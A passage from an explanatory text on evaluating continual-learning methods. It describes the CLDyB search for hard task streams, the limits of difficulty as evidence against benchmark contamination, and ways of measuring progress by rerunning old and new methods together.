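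Chen and colleagues designed CLDyB, whose difficult streams appeared earlier, to reduce both contamination and the crowding of scores near the top. Its pool contains 2.5 million images in 2,403 classes, drawn from 22 collections of existing images and four sets of AI-generated ones. The search builds a stream one task at a time:

1. It picks a class at random and keeps adding the class that the current networks find most similar to those already chosen, until the task has 20 classes. It repeats this to get many candidate tasks.
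2. It groups the candidates by how well each network handles them, and samples from every group so that the stream does not exploit a single weakness.
3. It estimates how much trouble each remaining candidate would cause, looking one task further ahead, and selects the worst.
4. It trains every method on that task and starts again with the updated networks.

The measure of trouble is

reward = average forgetting − average accuracy just after learning each task

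A candidate that led to 20 points of forgetting and 85% accuracy on newly learned tasks would get a reward of −65. One that led to 30 points of forgetting and 75% accuracy would get −45, so the search would favor it.

The resulting streams lowered final accuracy by 26% compared with random streams from the same pool. The search used five methods, but its streams were also hard for four methods it had not used.

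Hard tasks are less likely to be contaminated, because a network that had already learned the classes would probably tell them apart easily. But difficulty is only indirect evidence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tasks can be hard for other reasons, that the pretraining data are often inaccessible, and that nobody knows how much overlap makes a test invalid. The generated images do not rule out contamination either, since a picture of an unusual animal may resemble photographs the network has seen.

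The ranking on these streams matched the one on held-out datasets more closely than the CIFAR-100 ranking did. But the CIFAR-100 ranking differed only in the position of plain replay and the order of DualPrompt, LAE and PGP, which scored within 1.3 points of one another on that benchmark. CIFAR-100 still separated the three strongest methods from these three, but could not rank methods with nearly equal scores.

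When Chen and colleagues ran the search against one method at a time, the hardest streams differed between methods. LAE had most trouble with streams of dissimilar tasks, while plain replay had most trouble with similar ones. There is therefore no single hardest stream that could show which method is best. Newer methods were usually more accurate than their predecessors, but some were less robust. For example, PGP was less robust than the older DualPrompt.

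CLDyB by itself also cannot make scores from different years comparable. If researchers keep using the published streams, their scores come from the same test, but new methods and pretraining collections may gradually adapt to it. If they generate new streams, they also have to rerun the old methods, and the search for streams already takes a lot of computing.

### Whether progress can still be measured

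Even if every result depends on its set-up, researchers can learn whether continual learning is improving by running old and new methods together under current conditions. Cha and Cho did this and found, disappointingly, that a method from 2021 still beat most of its successors.

Some rankings of methods also hold despite large differences between papers. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, Li and colleagues list a published final accuracy of 13.1% for elastic weight consolidation and got 11.0% themselves. Vahedifar and colleagues got 12.9% with a different network. A learner that remembered only the last ten classes, and recognised them perfectly, would score 10%. The lowest iCaRL score in the same scenario is 21.5%, which is higher than the best score for elastic weight consolidation. These results give good reason to expect elastic weight consolidation alone to fail on this kind of stream.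 They do not show which method makes better use of memory, because iCaRL also stores images.

Progress can also come from better networks, and a company benefits either way. Researchers can separate the two effects by running the old and new methods on both the old and new networks. The *Flashbacks* experiments described earlier did this with three networks, and the choice of network affected the results far more than the paper's addition to iCaRL.

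The shop can measure progress in the same way. If it keeps last year's photographs and learning program, it can run the old and new programs on this year's stream, starting both from the same pretrained network. The new program is progress for this shop if it scores 4 points higher. If it does so in twenty shops with different products and delivery schedules, other shops have good reason to expect a gain too.
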